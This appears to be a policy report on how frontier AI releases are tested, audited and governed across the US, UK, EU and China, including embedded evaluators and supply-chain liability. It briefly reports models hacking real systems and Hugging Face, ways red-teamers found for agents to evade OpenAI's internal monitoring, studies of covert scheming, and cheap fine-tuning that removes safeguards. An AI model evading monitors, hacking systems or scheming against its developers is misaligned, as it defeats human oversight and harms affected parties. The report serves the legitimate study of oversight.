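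Meanwhile, the administration is relying on companies' promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' performance.

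### AISI tests by invitation

UK AISI has more money and a steadier position, but no power to stop a release. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it says its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it never endorses a model as safe. It withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. It also considered the science too new for certification. That was a fair judgement in 2024 and still is, because a change of method can easily alter a result.

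AISI is influential because it finds faults while developers can still fix them. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic had earlier given AISI models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. AISI looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences as a result. Customers might never hear about faults fixed this way, so the published reports probably understate how useful AISI is.

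In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. The decision worried officials, but AISI had no power to change it.

Anthropic's reasons are not public. One possible reason is that it had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations. Another is that its previous model had attacked real people's systems during an AISI test only weeks before. The second would be a legitimate concern, because a government laboratory that handles dangerous models has to keep them contained. But a company can give the same reason when it wants to avoid an awkward result, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

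The British government announced in 2024 that it planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which AISI called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later, a developer could still refuse it access. AISI is not asking for compulsory rules, and there is a case for this restraint. Developers share more with a partner than with an enforcer, and they volunteer much of AISI's most useful information. Parliament could preserve most of that goodwill with a narrow rule that still gives AISI no veto: a developer must offer AISI a minimum period of access to its most capable models, and must publish a reason if it refuses.

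### Testing together across borders

Developers would save time if governments accepted each other's test results, but this would only make sense if their tests gave the same results for the same model. In November 2024, institutes from ten countries and regions formed an international network to find out how closely their results agree. In a small first trial, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a document. The trial was meant more to compare the testers' methods than to judge the model.

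In the second exercise, led by Singapore in early 2025, the institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap varied by language and kind of harm. The institutes also used a language model to grade the answers and found that its grades sometimes differed from those of human graders. A laboratory that tests only in English and relies on an automatic grader would miss both problems.

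A third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on hacking. The institutes again spent much of their effort on testing methods, because choices such as how many attempts an agent gets can change its score substantially.

These exercises have made the institutes better at testing, but they used models that were already public and have not led to a common decision on any frontier model before its launch. In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members do not have to act on each other's findings, and China is not a member.

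### How China approves a chatbot

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Any such service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an official filing. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots.

The provider assesses the service itself or hires someone to do so. It then sends a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. Officials test the service with their own questions before the application goes to the national regulator. A company cannot lawfully launch the service until it has completed this process, called "filing", so filing works much like a licence. In July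 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed at its first attempt without a clear explanation, had asked its competitors what to change, and had spent months on the process. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

The pass marks come from TC260-003, a document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge applications.

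| Check | Questions in the provider's bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | At least 2,000, covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse what it should? | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last check stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse all difficult questions. The test must include questions on China's political system, history and culture, so the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

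### What a 90% pass is worth

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random. The approximate 95% interval for its true rate is:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.90 ± 0.019

The true rate is therefore probably between 88.1% and 91.9%, and a service that scores exactly 90% may well have a true rate below 90%. To be 95% sure that its true rate is at least 90%, a provider would need about 916 acceptable answers.

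A service with a true rate of 89% should fail, but it has about a 17% chance of passing a single test of 1,000 questions. If its provider drew five fresh samples and reported the best result, the chance would rise to about 60%. The sample of 300 is even less precise. A service that refuses 95% of the prohibited questions in that sample could have a true rate of between about 92.5% and 97.5%.

The average can also hide complete failure on some risks. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each would get about 32. A chatbot could give unacceptable answers to every question on three risks and still pass with 90%. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, though with about 32 questions per risk, each score would have a large margin of error.

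The provider writes the question bank, and this matters more than the arithmetic. Two companies can both score 93%, one on hard questions and the other on easy ones. The officials' own questions help check for this, and they probably affect who passes more than the published percentages do. Providers don't know those questions in advance, which makes the questions harder to train for, but a company that fails also has to guess why.

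The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups. Four would be familiar to Western testers: discrimination, violations of privacy and other personal rights, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The fifth is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes terrorism, violence and pornography, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. A truthful answer about a political event can therefore count as a failure. A high score shows that a chatbot behaves as the Chinese government wants, but the single percentage does not separate safety from censorship.

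The 90% figure also does not measure the abilities that worry CAISI and AISI. The test examines a chatbot's answers with its safeguards in place, so a model could pass and still be able to plan a serious cyberattack for anyone who got past its filters. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research or does not offer to the mainland public, including the unreleased models that caused several of the incidents of 2026.

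Other governments could still adopt China's testing procedure without its political content. China has shown that a state can require hundreds of services to pass a test before launch, with published sample sizes and a pass mark. CAISI and AISI have a harder task, because the help a model gives to someone building a weapon is much harder to measure than a refusal rate. But they could set and publish the rules that do not depend on the science, such as the minimum number of days for testing and what happens when a developer refuses it.

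## Who inside a company approves a release, and who checks that decision?

In the United States and Europe, the company that built a frontier model decides whether to release it. Senior executives usually make the decision on the advice of a safety team, and a committee of the board can question them. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company since August 2026, and OpenAI announced a similar programme in November, but none of these evaluators can stop a release.

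### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

Under Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, a company that signs the code must assign four responsibilities for managing large-scale risks: risk ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight.

The head of research would normally own the risk, which means she has to make sure that the tests happen and that her staff fix any problems the tests reveal. She also wants to release the model. The Code allows this conflict of interest because she controls the staff and the schedule, so nobody else could fix a problem as quickly.

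A chief risk officer would support and monitor her work. To be presumed compliant, the company must give this job to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The risk officer might notice, for example, that the testers gave the model only five attempts at each task, and ask for fifty.

The head of internal audit would provide assurance by checking whether the company set its threshold before seeing the scores and whether anyone overruled the testers. The audit head reports the findings to the board, but does not repeat the biology test. A board committee oversees the process and can ask the chief executive why three weeks is long enough. Banks divide responsibility for risk in much the same way.

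The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on these four responsibilities because companies most need clarification there, and it provides a checklist based on the legal text and the practice of other safety-critical industries. The commitment also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk officer cannot rerun a doubtful test.

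Companies had already made a similar promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where they agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for safety. A company could keep that promise while giving one executive all the roles, which the Code is meant to prevent.

### When testers answer to the people who want to ship

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

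The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about model cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the story, executives called for faster testing in company emails, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, staff found the problem but could not get anyone to act on it.

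A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and handed subjects such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the people leading this work all reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

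Testers who work inside product teams see the model early, know how it works and can get a fault fixed before launch week. A separate team may receive the model late and be ignored. But if the person who sets a tester's pay and deadlines is also responsible for the launch, the tester has good reason to choose an easier test or report a borderline result as a pass. A company could seat testers with the product team, have someone else decide their pay, and let them take disagreements straight to the board.

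OpenAI's directors have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this promise when the company restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important of 20 concessions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it can use that power well only if it hears about problems, and executives have little incentive to report every doubt.

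### An audit process from 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out a detailed process for internal checks. The process borrows methods from aerospace, finance and medical devices, and each of its five stages produces documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
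| Mapping | Find out who worked on the product, interview them and list ways it could fail | Stakeholder map, interview transcripts, failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' records | Audit checklist, descriptions of the model and its data |
| Testing | Try to make the system break the company's principles | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Decide what the results mean and what to repair | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

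The company then makes a "go/no-go" decision. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, contains the other documents so that someone can later trace why the company built and approved the product as it did.

Much of this is now ordinary practice. System cards are longer versions of the "model cards" that the auditors collected, and developers routinely attack their own models before releasing them. NIST's framework also has its own go/no-go decision. Companies have been slower to adopt the interviews and the design history file, at least in public. System cards include test scores but rarely record who objected to the release and what answer they got.

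The researchers demonstrated the process on two imaginary products, a photo booth triggered by smiles and a tool for screening reports of child abuse, so they did not show that it improves real decisions. The process also suits products with a definite purpose better than general-purpose models, whose users keep finding new uses for them. The researchers acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that outside audits would still be needed.

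### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to check that the controls are effective, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by models.

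This arrangement resembles the EU Code's division of responsibilities. The board committee is the most useful part, because a director who has read an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance.

The pact has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. A company that hired no auditor would face some embarrassment and might displease the president. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

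California's SB 53 is a partial remedy because it requires large developers to keep any promise of an outside audit that they write into their safety frameworks.

### What an outsider can conclude

An auditor's access limits what an audit can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which the paper calls the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

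The group recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Its members include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour. All three would gain work if companies followed the advice, but stating the level is still useful because a buyer could otherwise easily mistake a week spent questioning a chatbot for an inspection of the whole company.

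In a query-only test, an outside tester sends the model prompts and reads its answers. A tester who gets working instructions for a weapon has proved that the model can give them, but one who doesn't may have used poor prompts. The test doesn't show how the company guards the model or uses it internally.

OpenAI often gives its testers more than this, including early versions, models without safeguards and, for some, the model's written reasoning. In return, contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing and to treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. A tester who found something alarming in a model would need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding, even if OpenAI never released the model.

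A document review also covers the company's reasoning. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain the model for biology or hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, so METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but would not share them, so METR could judge the experiments but not whether the results should have stopped the release.

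Reviewers can also catch differences between a company's public and private accounts, which querying the model cannot reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

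Embedded staff can pursue questions as they arise, within the limits the company sets. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). OpenAI now monitors those runs for its strongest models. A reviewer who only read a description of the monitoring system might have missed this gap.

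Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. This is the best argument for embedding evaluators. Apollo wants to do the embedding itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

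Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six of them can use internal tools on equipment that Anthropic supplies. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

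| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees tell them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
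| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to that run's records and versions of the model |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems visible inside the model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's work at Anthropic produced the first substantial result. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast when it included other companies' models in the calculation.

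Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully examine the basis for such different figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That is a real concern, since faster rivals would add to the risk, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons.

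Because METR has the right to disclose the redactions, readers can tell how much they have to take on trust. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers have to take far more on trust in the November report. Someone other than METR should still read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

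OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

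*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, acknowledges that Transluce's access is not "employee-like" and describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, but Transluce can report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also gives its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

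The worst restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use, so the ban keeps the public from hearing about the cases that made embedding assessors necessary. Delaying publication would protect OpenAI's plans nearly as well, and OpenAI already asks assessors for time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

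Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an awkward fact. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

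Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says Altman has not yet kept his promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. That seems right, because an evaluator whose main audience is the company's own researchers is closer to a supplier than to an auditor, though help with debugging is valuable.

### Who chooses, pays and accredits the auditor

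Both companies picked their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff, to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

Payment is a limited threat to outside evaluators' independence. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and METR is funded by donations, though both accept free computing from the companies they assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and never makes payment depend on the result. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access, and if it publishes a harsh report, it may lose that access, along with most of its ability to do the work.

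Anthropic's rule is that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but its interest in those sales makes it an odd choice of evaluator.

No official body accredits frontier AI auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for an assessment, and Transluce will report how its own conditions compare with the standard. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme, standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want policymakers to create an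 "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

Financial auditing is the model for outside checks on AI release decisions. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. The act also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and it required a committee of each company's independent directors to choose the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

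AI companies could adopt the last rule immediately by letting their board committees hire the evaluators. The rest is harder to transfer because an accountant checks the books against settled rules, while an AI auditor often has to work out what counts as safe enough before judging whether the company has achieved it.

Liability for a careless audit is also unsettled. Suppose an evaluator overlooks an obvious fault, a hospital buys the system because of the evaluator's report, and the system harms patients. The hospital has no contract with the evaluator. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for mere negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit, because it feared unlimited claims. Investors later gained stronger rights under securities law, but buyers of AI have no equivalent.

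Full liability could bankrupt a small nonprofit auditor and would discourage others from starting, but an auditor with no liability risks only its reputation. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires agreement on what established practice is.

### Separating the money from the choice

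The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. Developers that opt in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditors and assign one to each audit, so that a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.

The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The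 experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone achieved. Emissions are also far easier to re-measure than a model's tendencies.

The auditors' wages would be affordable. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Four assessments of that size a year at each of six developers would require about 13 people. At an assumed $400,000 per person, they would cost roughly $5 million a year, excluding computing costs. Finding 13 suitable people might be harder than paying them, because the developers are trying to hire them too.

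The arrangement would have drawbacks besides its expense. A newly assigned team would need weeks to learn systems that METR's staff already know, and new models now appear every few weeks. Rotating auditors would spread a company's secrets among more people. A federal body could also face political pressure, as the dispute over CAISI's staff suggests. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to account for this in the body's design.

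The opt-in is the weakest part of the plan, because a developer with something to hide would stay out. A state that makes audits compulsory, as Illinois will from 2028, could fix this by requiring developers to accept the auditor the clearinghouse assigns.

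## Who is responsible when a system is built from other companies' parts?

Few companies build a whole AI product themselves. A bank or hospital usually buys an application from a vendor, and the vendor has often built it on a third company's model. An evaluator at any one of these companies therefore sees only part of the product. The EU's AI Act treats one company as the provider of each high-risk system and gives the others lighter duties. If the product harms someone, the victim may be able to sue several companies, and the contracts between them then largely determine who pays.

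### Six links

A typical chain has six links, although one company can fill several of them.

| Link | What it can test | What it can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where its data came from and how accurate they are | The data and their labels | Which products will depend on the data |
| Model developer | The model's abilities, refusals and resistance to attack | The training and the version on offer | The records, tools and users that customers connect to the model |
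| Firm that adapts the model | Whether further training weakened the safeguards | The adapted model | The original training data |
| Application builder | The complete product, in a trial setting | Instructions, filters, tools and permissions | The inside of a rented model |
| Deployer | The product with its own staff, customers and records | Settings, access and when a person steps in | The product's code and the suppliers further up |
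| User | The answers they receive | What they type or upload | Almost everything else |

Application builders and deployers come closest to testing the real product, but they know least about the model inside it.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described this problem in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They used the term "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as a company's limited view of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. For example, a bank knows its vendor and may know whose model the vendor rents, but it is unlikely to know who labelled the training data.

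A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application gives a model before the user types anything. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each company in a chain can add its own instructions, and the companies and users further down often don't know about them. A bank might tell its chatbot never to discuss fees without knowing that the vendor has told it to answer every question. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that different companies may also compress the model, personalise it or connect it to tools. The developer may have run its safety tests before any of these changes were made.

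*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a warning about a risk may never reach the company using a system. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know that it created one, or may have supplied a part that is dangerous only in combination with another. A contract that requires suppliers to disclose known faults addresses confidentiality, but someone has to test the finished product to find the other risks.

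### Someone else's job

Engineers can also overlook a risk because they think it is another company's responsibility. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought that addressing the questions in responsible-AI guidelines was beyond their power or not part of their job. They each worked on one module and expected whoever came before or after them in the supply chain to deal with its effects on people.

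Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is. The engineers were partly right, because someone who trains a general language model cannot know when a particular hospital wants an alarm to sound. Guidelines written for a person who controls the whole system give that engineer little to do. A company could instead ask for something the engineer can provide, such as a list of the inputs the module expects and what happens when it receives others.

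More recent research tries to describe what AI supply chains look like. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) models them as directed graphs, in which points represent components and arrows show which components feed into others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* documents real chains, because their structure affects which regulations can work. For example, if 5,000 applications depended on the same five models, a regulator could reach all of them through five developers, but if each application combined dozens of small components, the regulator would have to focus on the finished products.

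### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Testing each part separately can miss faults that arise from how the parts interact. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how readily to warn nurses after surgery. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

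System A's vendor then updates it with data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. Suppose the update moves a patient from "high risk" to "medium risk". System C now raises an alarm later for that patient, because its makers set its thresholds using A's old scores. The hospital's warnings can get worse even though System A has improved and nobody has changed System C.

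Schnurr thinks this update would probably not count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, because A's vendor had planned for it. If so, the Act would not require a new conformity assessment, and it is unclear who should check the four systems together. The hospital is the obvious candidate, since only it has all four. It would need advance notice of updates and a copy of the system to test them on, and its contracts should guarantee both.

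### The provider and the deployer

The provider must test a high-risk system before selling it, but the deployer has lighter duties. According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, manage the data fed into it, and keep logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents, and tell workers and other affected people when they use such a system. The summary lists no duty to test the system before using it.

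A company can become the provider without having built anything. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text on supply chains, lists three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A company that rents a general chatbot and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the model. Schnurr finds it less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs. Counting such use could make thousands of ordinary employers providers by accident, but never counting it would let an employer avoid the rules by having staff paste CVs into a chat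 window and copy out the ranking.

AI agents make the test harder to apply, because they may start doing high-risk work that no one assigned to them. Schnurr considers the rule on new purposes poorly suited to such cases. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft Commission guidelines would extend the high-risk rules to connected systems and agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help identify a high-risk system, but not necessarily the company responsible for it.

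When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but must help its successor. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. Suppliers of models, tools and other parts must also agree in writing on the information and assistance they will give the provider. The European Union added fines for breaking either duty, but both duties apply only when the other high-risk rules do.

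The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable for a small firm that never intended its writing assistant to judge job applicants, but a large developer can also easily add such a statement to its terms. The separate rule on written agreements may still apply to that developer as a supplier, but a small vendor has little power to negotiate a good agreement.

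### What model developers must pass on

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses their models for high-risk work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule, which requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. One covers training, testing and evaluation results, and the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request it. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

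The law firm Steptoe (2024) explains that the documents for companies building on another company's model must give them a good understanding of its abilities and limits and enable them to meet their own legal duties. The documents must at least cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and information about its training data. This minimum does not expressly include the evaluation results that regulators can request. A vendor that wants to know how often the model followed hidden instructions in testing should therefore ask for that figure in its contract.

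A firm that adapts another company's model may legally become the provider of a new model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the EU AI Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The firm then has to document only its own changes.

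A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text. Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A vendor that trained this model further on 100 million tokens of banking conversations would use about 2.4 × 10²⁰, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

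The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that firms that modify or fine-tune a model are not automatically subject to all of a provider's duties, and this is deliberate. The test for whether they are is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used to modify the model rather than how dangerous the result is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A better rule would keep the compute test for paperwork and separately require anyone who retrains a model to repeat its safety tests before supplying it to others.

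### Open-source parts

Many products contain open-source software, which anyone may use and alter free of charge. The AI Act does not apply to open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans or have transparency duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the model's weights and basic technical information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

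Someone who publishes a free tool needs no written agreement with a company that puts it in a high-risk system. This exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of such a model would probably struggle to sign an agreement with every company that downloads it, and may not know who those companies are.

These rules leave most of the work to the company that chose the free part. This seems fair, because that company earns money from the product and can inspect an open model more closely than one it rents. But it has to do that inspection itself, because a volunteer's web page can't substitute for a test report.

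### Compensation in the EU

The AI Act's duties do not by themselves entitle an injured person to compensation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

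A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, its effect on other products and its cybersecurity. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale.

Victims rarely have a company's test records. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court will presume a defect if:

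- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use

A court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Good test records therefore help a careful company defend itself, which may be hard without them.

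If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The maker of a component can avoid liability if the fault lies in the design of the product that someone else put it in. Free software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that sells a product containing it is still liable for the product.

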